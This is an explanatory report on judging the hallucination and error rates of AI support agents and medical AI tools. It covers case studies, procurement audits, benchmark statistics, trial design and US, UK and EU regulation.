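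*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) studies how to correct scores for the errors of the AI judge that assigned them. The correction divides by the judge's sensitivity plus its specificity minus one, which equals 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that can't tell good answers from bad. When this number is small, any mistake in the correction grows. When it differs between two models being compared, applying the same correction to both can make the comparison less accurate than using the uncorrected scores.

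Fiedler tested two judges on answers to biology exam questions. The judges' values were 0.09 and 0.18 for answers from Google's Gemma 3, but 0.38 and 0.53 for answers from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. In one comparison, using the same correction for both models put the less accurate model first with high confidence. These results may not apply to support chats, and some judges did better on other subjects, but a vendor can't assume that a judge treats all models alike.

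A claim like "65% fewer" can be wrong if the judge misses a larger share of one model's errors than the other's. Suppose two models each hallucinate in 2% of answers, and the judge finds 90% of the first model's errors but only 45% of the second's, perhaps because the second writes more smoothly. The measured rates would be 1.8% and 0.9%, and a vendor could advertise in good faith a 50% reduction that never happened. To rule this out, Intercom would have to publish the judge's error rates on answers from both Apex and Sonnet 4.6.

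### Nurses who pretend to be patients

Hippocratic AI sells voice agents that talk to patients by phone, and it tests them with far more people than any other company in this section does. *Polaris (2024)*, the first paper on its system, reports that more than 1,100 US nurses and 130 physicians posed as patients in whole conversations with the software and then rated it. On average, they considered it about as good as human nurses on measures including medical safety and bedside manner.

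By March 2025, Hippocratic AI had hired 6,234 clinicians, who made 307,038 test calls. Hippocratic AI reports that accuracy started at about 80% and rose as the company corrected the errors the clinicians found. In *Polaris 3.0 Safety Constellation Architecture*, the company claims a clinical accuracy of 99.38% for the version released in March 2025.

Using human testers is a strength, because a nurse can recognise dangerous advice that a language model might accept and can ask the follow-up question a patient would ask. The sample is also large. If all 300,000 calls had tested the same version, the margin of error on 99.38% would be only about 0.03 percentage points. But the software was corrected several times during the testing, so only calls made to the final version count towards its score. Those calls should also use new scenarios, because software can pass an old one after its developers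 have fixed that particular mistake.

The meaning of 99.38% depends on whether it measures calls or individual pieces of advice. If it measures calls, 62 in 10,000 contain wrong advice. If it measures pieces of advice, and a call contains ten of them with independent errors, about 6% of calls contain at least one error. Neither figure is a hallucination rate, since wrong advice also includes other kinds of error.

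Hippocratic AI deserves credit for also reporting how severe errors are. *Polaris 5.0*, which reports more than 725,000 test calls, classifies advice as correct, wrong but harmless, potentially causing minor harm, or potentially causing severe harm. A hospital can use this breakdown to decide whether the remaining errors are tolerable, which it can't do with a single percentage.

The larger doubt is whether the sample represents real patients, because a nurse who plays a patient knows which symptoms matter and probably describes them clearly. When Bean and colleagues had members of the public consult chatbots, many left out essential symptoms, and the chatbots did much worse than they had on complete descriptions. Hippocratic AI's own *Perfecting Human–AI Interaction at Clinical Scale (2026)*, which draws on more than 115 million live interactions, similarly describes real calls with poor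 audio, indirect requests and patients who change language partway through.

Hippocratic AI's *Built For Trust* claims that more than 200 million live interactions "confirm that field performance matches simulated safety testing". The number of interactions can't confirm this by itself. Clinicians would have to review a random sample of recorded live calls by the same standard as the test calls, so that the company could compare the two error rates. This would take only a tiny fraction of the calls, since reviewing 10,000 would give a margin of error of about 0.15 percentage points at an error rate of 0.62%. Patient satisfaction can't replace this review, because patients may not know that the advice was wrong.

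### One error in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarises patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. At least four large Texas hospitals were giving the company patient data for these summaries.

In September 2024, Texas attorney general Ken Paxton announced a settlement with Pieces that his office called the first of its kind. After investigating the company under the state's deceptive trade practices law, the office alleged that the advertised figures were probably inaccurate and might have misled hospitals about the product's safety. Pieces denied wrongdoing and said it had represented its hallucination rate accurately. It also said the attorney general's press release misrepresented the settlement.

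Pieces paid no fine. It agreed that if it advertises such a measure, it will explain what the measure means and how it calculated it, or have an independent auditor substantiate the claim. It also agreed to warn customers about known harmful uses of its products. The case was settled, so no court decided whether the figure was false, and the public did not learn the true rate.

To support the claim, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 independent summaries without finding a severe hallucination. The rule of three would then put the 95% upper limit on the rate at one in 100,000. Hippocratic AI's 307,038 test calls would have been just enough if they had all tested one version and produced no severe error. Reviewers would also have to compare each summary with the patient's record, and at five minutes each, 300,000 reviews would take 25,000 hours.

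Such a claim depends heavily on how "severe" is defined. In the pilot at the University of California, Davis, doctors rated 2.5% of draft notes as containing a hallucination with serious potential for harm, which is 2,500 times the rate Pieces advertised. This doesn't prove Pieces wrong, because the products and documents differed. A gap of that size could reflect better software, corrections made before anyone counted the errors, or a definition of "severe" that excludes nearly everything. The settlement's requirement to publish the definition is therefore more useful to a hospital than a more precise rate would be.

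### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, has also acted against companies over claims about how well their AI works. In April 2025, it announced a case against Workado, which advertised its program for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that the program was only 53% accurate on general writing in independent tests, close to a coin toss, and that Workado had developed the model mainly on academic texts.

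A vendor of support agents could make the same mistake by testing on tidy questions taken from help-centre titles, then advertising the result as if it applied to everything customers type. The FTC's order against Workado, which became final in August 2025, bars the company from making claims about its products' effectiveness without competent and reliable evidence, and requires it to keep that evidence.

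An earlier case involved DoNotPay, which had promoted its chatbot service as "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged in September 2024 that the company had never tested whether the chatbot's output matched the work of a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to stop claiming that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence.

Neither case concerned a hallucination rate, but the general rule against deceptive advertising also applies to claims about such rates. The rule requires a company to have adequate evidence when it makes an objective claim, but not to publish it. Intercom could therefore have sound internal tests that support its 99.9% figure, but a shop deciding whether to buy Fin would have to ask to see them.

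## What evidence would justify relying on such a system?

Evidence about errors is useful only if the buyer acts on it. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) describes a purchase in which reviewers found serious mistakes in the products offered, but the scoring rules gave them very little weight.

### Ontario's 20 approved scribes

Supply Ontario, the Canadian province's purchasing agency, drew up a list of approved ambient scribes for doctors and other health workers. It gave every bidder the same two recordings of simulated consultations. The vendors ran the recordings through their software and submitted the notes, which medical professionals assessed for accuracy and completeness.

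All 20 scribes that won approval had made mistakes:

- Nine invented information, such as a referral for therapy, an order for blood tests, or a statement that there were "no masses found". Nobody had mentioned any of these.
- Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed.
- Seventeen left out key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two notes, and six did so in both.

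Two recordings are far too few to rank the products. Every vendor also worked from the same audio, so one hard-to-hear drug name could account for many of the 12 drug errors. The pooled result for invented content is more informative. If each note had the same independent chance of containing an invention, nine scribes in 20 would correspond to about 26% of notes, which is within the range that larger audits have found.

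Accuracy was worth 20 of the 530 points in the scoring, or 4%. A bidder's presence in Ontario was worth 159 points, or 30%. Bidders needed 371 points in total, with no minimum for any single criterion at this stage, so a bidder could score zero for accuracy, security and bias controls and still reach 407.

The vendors also produced their notes while the reviewers were not watching. They signed a statement that they had not edited the notes, but the auditor general, Shelley Spence, warned that they could have processed the recordings several times. If a scribe makes a mistake in half its notes, and the mistakes vary between attempts, five attempts will produce at least one clean note 97% of the time (1 − 0.5⁵).

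Under the guidelines, doctors were supposed to review each note, but the software was not required to make them confirm that they had. Spence recommended adding a confirmation step, and Supply Ontario replied that it would look into whether future contracts could require one.

According to CP24's *Ontario AI used to take notes in medical appointments ‘hallucinated’ in testing* (2026), Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible, defended the programme by saying that doctors make the final decisions, the errors arose in testing and not in real use, and the software saves doctors about five hours a week. The time saved matters, but it is not evidence of accuracy. The point about testing is weak because a test is supposed to keep faulty products out of real use, and these products were approved anyway. Leaving final decisions to doctors helps only if they catch the errors, and in the simulation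 by Biro and colleagues, doctors missed two-thirds of the errors in drafted replies.

Supply Ontario refused to give accuracy more weight in future purchases, but it agreed to set minimum scores, which may be more useful. With a minimum score for accuracy, a vendor couldn't offset errors such as recording the wrong drug with points for having a local office.

### A test on the buyer's own questions

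A buyer should write its own test, withhold the questions from the vendor until the day of the test, and watch the software answer them. The best source of questions is a random sample of past messages, with spelling mistakes left in, because vendors' sample questions tend to be tidier than what people type.

A random sample will contain few of the questions that most often lead to inventions. If 3% of a shop's customers start from a false premise, a sample of 300 messages will include about nine of them. The buyer therefore needs to add more of these, along with questions that its documents don't answer. Suppose the shop tests 300 questions of each type:

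| Type of question | Share of real messages | Wrong answers in the test |
|---|---|---|
| The documents contain the answer | 90% | 1% |
| The documents do not contain the answer | 7% | 15% |
| The customer has a false premise | 3% | 20% |

The agent got 12% of the test questions wrong, but that figure exaggerates its everyday error rate, because two-thirds of the test questions were unusual. Weighting each row's error rate by its share of real messages gives 2.55%. A vendor that tested only questions answered in its documents would report 1%. The shop needs the error rate for each row as well as the weighted average, to see which questions the agent should pass to staff.

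A test should pair each question that has a false premise with a similar one whose premise is true. For example, one customer might ask about a shop's "60-day refund window" when the 60 days apply only to exchanges, and another might correctly mention the "60-day exchange window." An agent that contradicts both customers is disputing premises without checking them.

Even if a system gives 300 answers of one type without an error, the rule of three shows only that its error rate for that type is probably below 1%.

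### Ten answers in a row

A conversation usually contains several answers, and an error in any of them can mislead the customer. If each answer is correct 98% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance that ten answers are all correct is

0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82

so nearly one conversation in five contains a false answer. The figure would be lower if errors clustered in a few difficult conversations, which they probably do. The buyer can find out by grading whole conversations.

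Repeating the same request measures another kind of reliability, consistency. Tau-bench, a test that the support-software company Sierra published in 2024, has a language model play a customer who wants, for example, to return or exchange an order. The agent being tested must follow the shop's policy and make the right changes in a database. Its consistency score, pass^k, is the chance that the agent succeeds in all k attempts at a task, averaged across tasks.

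To estimate it, the tester runs each task n times and counts the successes, c. The estimate for one task is

C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. If an agent succeeds in eight of ten runs, its estimated chance of succeeding three times out of three is 56 ÷ 120, or 47%.

When tau-bench appeared, GPT-4o completed fewer than half of the tasks on average, and its pass^8, the chance of completing the same task in all eight attempts, was below 25% on the retail tasks. Models have improved greatly since then, so these results don't indicate how well current products perform. The gap between success on one attempt and success on all eight is still worth measuring, because an average success rate doesn't show it.

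Two agents can each succeed in 90% of attempts but differ in pass^8, the average chance of completing a task in all eight attempts. If one agent has a 10% chance of failing at any task, its pass^8 is 43% (0.9⁸). If the other always completes the same nine tasks out of ten and always fails at the remaining one, its pass^8 is 90%. The second agent is easier to manage because the shop can identify the tasks it fails at and give them to staff.

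An agent that passes Tau-bench consistently can still tell customers something false, because the benchmark checks only the final state of the database and whether the reply includes certain required facts.

### Grading the answers

The graders should not work for the vendor or depend on the sale. Before they see any answers, the buyer should write down what counts as a hallucination, an omission and a severe error, and whether graders will score each sentence, answer or conversation. Publishing these rules lets other buyers compare products and prevents anyone from relaxing the rules after a bad result. In the audit by Fox and colleagues, changing only the grading instructions more than tripled the share of notes judged faulty.

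At least two people should grade each answer independently, without knowing whether software or an employee wrote it. Their overall rate of agreement can be misleading when errors are rare. Suppose each grader flags 20 of 1,000 answers, and they have no flagged answer in common. They still agree on 960 answers, or 96%, although they have not agreed on a single error. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected from chance:

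kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Here chance agreement is 96.08%, so kappa is slightly below zero, and the grading rules need more work before anyone uses them to judge a product. An LLM judge can grade additional answers once people have measured its errors on the same material.

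### From a silent trial to a randomised one

In a silent trial, the software writes answers to live questions, but nobody acts on them, and staff reply to customers as usual. Graders then compare the two sets of answers, which gives the buyer error rates for both the software and its own employees. A silent trial also exposes the software to missing order numbers, angry messages and questions that nobody thought to include in the test.

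A silent trial of an AI customer-support agent can't show how a customer would have responded to it. If the agent would have asked for a delivery date and the employee didn't, the conversations diverge, and only the first replies are comparable. Similarly, reviewers in a silent trial of an AI medical scribe can compare its notes with recordings, but they can't tell how many errors a doctor relying on those notes would have caught.

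A randomised trial can answer these questions. The shop randomly assigns each customer to the agent or to staff, and keeps that assignment if the customer returns. If the shop let the agent choose its conversations, staff would receive the difficult ones and look less accurate than they are. For the same reason, conversations the agent hands over to staff should still count in the agent's group.

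The trial needs to measure correctness and harm as well as resolution or time saved. For a shop, harm includes refunds promised by mistake, refunds wrongly refused, and customers who come back weeks later because they acted on a false answer. LinkedIn's live test measured resolution but not whether the answers were true. The Penda Health study in Nairobi shows that graders can assess errors during real work. A trial of AI scribes should compare the signed notes with recordings to find errors the doctor missed.

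Detecting a small difference in error rates requires a large sample. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in wrong answers from 1% to 2%, at the usual 5% significance level, a buyer must grade about 2,300 conversations in each group. To detect a rise from 0.1% to 0.2%, it must grade about 23,500 in each group. Few buyers can run a trial large enough to measure rare, severe errors, so they have to keep checking for these errors after launch.

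### After every change

A test result applies to one combination of model, instructions and documents. When any of these changes, the buyer should rerun a fixed set of questions before the new version reaches customers. The buyer should also add some new questions each time, because developers may have tuned the system to the old ones.

Regular reviews of live conversations can catch unannounced changes. Suppose a shop grades 100 random conversations a week and investigates whenever three or more contain a false answer. If the true rate is 1%, the shop will investigate needlessly in about 8% of weeks. If the rate jumps to 5%, it has about an 88% chance of noticing in the first week. A lower trigger would catch problems sooner but cause more false alarms.

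The contract should require the vendor to give notice before replacing the model. Otherwise the shop may learn of the replacement only from a change in the error rate.

### How many errors are tolerable?

The people who do the job now provide the most useful comparison. Suppose a shop handles 50,000 returns questions a year and its staff give a false answer to 1% of them. As in the earlier example, a staff reply costs $5, a resolved conversation with the agent costs $0.99, and a false refund promise costs $100. If h is the staff's error rate, a is the agent's, and every error is a false promise, the agent is cheaper when

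0.99 + 100a < 5 + 100h

With h at 1%, the agent remains cheaper until its error rate reaches about 5%, which would mean 2,500 false answers a year instead of 500.

The calculation counts only the shop's money. When an agent wrongly refuses a refund, the customer bears the loss and the shop may even gain. The shop should therefore also limit the harm to customers:

tolerable error rate = acceptable harms per year ÷ (answers per year × share of errors that cause harm)

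A shop's assistant might give 50,000 answers a year, with a quarter of its errors costing a customer money. If the shop accepts at most 125 such errors a year, the highest acceptable error rate is 125 ÷ (50,000 × 0.25), or 1%. Severe and minor errors need separate limits, because a fall in minor errors could otherwise hide a rise in severe ones.

Matching the staff's error rate is not always enough. An assistant that relies on an outdated page can give everyone the same wrong answer on the same day, while one employee's misunderstanding affects only the customers who reach that employee. And if an instant, free service attracts three times as many questions, the same error rate produces three times as many errors.

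In other settings, the staff's rate is too strict a standard, and the buyer should compare the software with what people would do without it. A patient with a question at three in the morning may be choosing between software and no answer. The NOHARM test showed that no answer can be the more dangerous option.

### What official rules ask for

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. Under the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), software that advises clinicians is not a device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, and it must work from medical information such as records and published studies, support a professional's judgement without replacing it, and let that professional review the basis for each recommendation.

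For the last condition, the FDA recommends that the developer explain in plain language how it built and validated the software, including the data and the results of clinical studies. The software should also point out missing inputs. The FDA does not consider the condition met for urgent decisions, because a clinician would have too little time to check. The developer's explanation is useful evidence for a hospital to request, but the guidance is not binding and sets no maximum error rate.

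Software that advises patients or caregivers counts as a medical device, although the FDA chooses not to enforce its requirements for some low-risk products. In practice, the FDA has barely applied these rules to chatbots. According to MedTech Dive, no medical device on the US market uses generative AI in a regulated way.

In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how it should regulate such devices. Its discussion paper proposes no change in policy (Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper*, 2026), but it outlines a process much like the one described above. The agency would rate each function by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Developers would start with benchmarks, then confirm the results in clinical use and monitor the product in proportion to its risk (AuntMinnie's *FDA issues discussion paper on GenAI medical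 devices*). The agency drew partly on how clinicians earn their credentials (passage quoted in RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). According to the paper, tools for patients may need tighter controls because patients are less able to recognise errors (Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026).

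The paper drew more than 500 comments with competing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Groups representing hospitals and doctors want developers to be responsible for safety and performance, and argue that developers are best equipped to evaluate their tools (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). That argument is persuasive for the underlying model, but less so for a clinic's own documents, note templates and patients, which a developer may never see.

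In Britain, whether an AI scribe counts as a medical device depends on the purpose its manufacturer gives it. The MHRA describes two scribes that work identically and only summarise consultations. If one manufacturer advertises that its scribe "guides diagnosis and treatment planning", that scribe is a medical device and the other is not. The Royal College of Physicians objects that similar products could face different rules because of their marketing. The MHRA does insist that manufacturers reduce known hazards, including hallucination, through design before they rely on warnings.

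This guidance, from July 2026, also made part of the Ontario audit out of date, because many scribes no longer need to be registered as Class I medical devices, the lowest-risk class. Spence had cited England as a model because its health service told hospitals to use only scribes with that registration.

NHS England asks for more evidence than the regulator does. Its *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* tells hospitals and clinics to ask suppliers for evidence on errors and omissions, including tests with the clinicians who would use the product. Each organisation must write a safety case and a hazard log, and pilots may last up to four months. After launch, the organisation should audit notes and collect monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter to hospital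 leaders, adds that contracts should give hospitals the right to monitor performance, including when the supplier updates its model.

These requirements come closest to staged evaluation but have two large gaps. NHS England sets no maximum error rate. Suppliers also self-certify for its national registry, and officials check only that their submissions are complete, so being listed is not evidence that a scribe is accurate.

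Under AB 3030, a California law in force since January 2025, a clinic that uses generative AI to write to patients about their health must tell them so and explain how to reach a person. This requirement does not apply if a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message. The law requires no evidence that the messages are accurate or that the review catches errors.

The European Union's AI Act goes further, requiring risk management, human oversight and a statement of accuracy in the instructions for use for systems it classes as high-risk. But an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). A shop's returns assistant would not normally count as high-risk.

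### A shop's returns assistant

The shop with 50,000 returns questions a year has set a limit of 1% for false answers, the same as its staff's error rate. It draws 1,000 questions at random from last year's messages, and independent graders find four wrong answers. That is 0.4%, with a 95% upper bound of about 0.9%, so the agent passes. With seven wrong answers it would have failed, because the measured rate would be 0.7% but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.3%.

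The shop also tests the agent on 300 questions that no page answers, and it invents answers to 30. Such questions are rare in the random sample, so this failure hardly affected the 0.4%. The shop tells the agent to pass such questions to staff, then tests it on 300 new ones, because success on the old ones might show only that someone had fixed those cases.

The shop then runs a two-week silent trial, which might reveal that customers often combine problems, such as a gift-card purchase from the outlet, that its separate pages don't cover together. After fixing these gaps, the shop randomly assigns half its customers to the agent. It follows them for at least 60 days, since a customer who was given a false exchange date may not discover the mistake sooner.

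During the trial, the shop should honour every refund the agent promises. Courts may hold it to those promises anyway, and honouring them shifts some of the customers' losses into the shop's own accounts. This policy doesn't help customers whom the agent wrongly refused, so graders need to look for those cases separately.

If the agent stays within the limit, the shop has good grounds to rely on it for ordinary returns, because most errors are reversible, their cost is known, and there are enough cases to measure them. When the shop shortens its refund period to 21 days, it should rerun the refund questions before the new rule takes effect.

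### A medication-advice line

A clinic wants software to answer patients' questions about their medicines. One patient has missed an evening dose of a blood thinner and asks whether to take two tablets tomorrow. A wrong answer could lead to a serious bleed or a clot, and correcting the answer later would not undo the harm.

Suppose the clinic receives 20,000 such questions a year and wants no more than one seriously wrong answer every two years, or one in 40,000 answers. By the rule of three, supporting that rate would take about 120,000 independent test answers without a serious error, which is more than the clinic could realistically grade.

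The clinic then audits the pharmacists who currently answer the questions and finds one serious error per 1,000 answers, or about 20 a year. Requiring the software to do at least as well reduces the test to about 3,000 faultless answers, which is a large but feasible project. The test should include messages from ordinary patients, because Bean and colleagues found that they often leave out important details.

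This test is still necessary even if pharmacists approve each draft. If they catch only a third of serious errors, as the doctors in the drafted-reply simulation did, the drafts must contain fewer than 1.5 serious errors per 1,000 to match the current service. The clinic can measure its own pharmacists' catch rate by planting errors in practice drafts.

A safer design would have pharmacists write the answers to common questions in advance. The software would only identify the drug and the situation, select the approved text, and pass everything else to a pharmacist. It could still choose the wrong text, so graders would check the selection. The software should also ask the patient to confirm the drug's name before it sends an answer.

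In the United States, the product's legal status also depends on who reads its output. Software that uses current official labelling to warn a clinician about a drug interaction can fall outside device regulation, according to the FDA, but software that gives the advice directly to a patient is a device.

A silent trial is easy to arrange, because the pharmacists already answer the questions and the software can draft replies alongside them. The randomised trial that follows should start with drafts that a pharmacist approves. It should count wrong advice, emergency visits and the time each patient waits, since a slow answer about a missed dose can also do harm. Emergency visits will be too rare for a single clinic to detect a difference, so several clinics would need to run the trial together, using the same grading rules.
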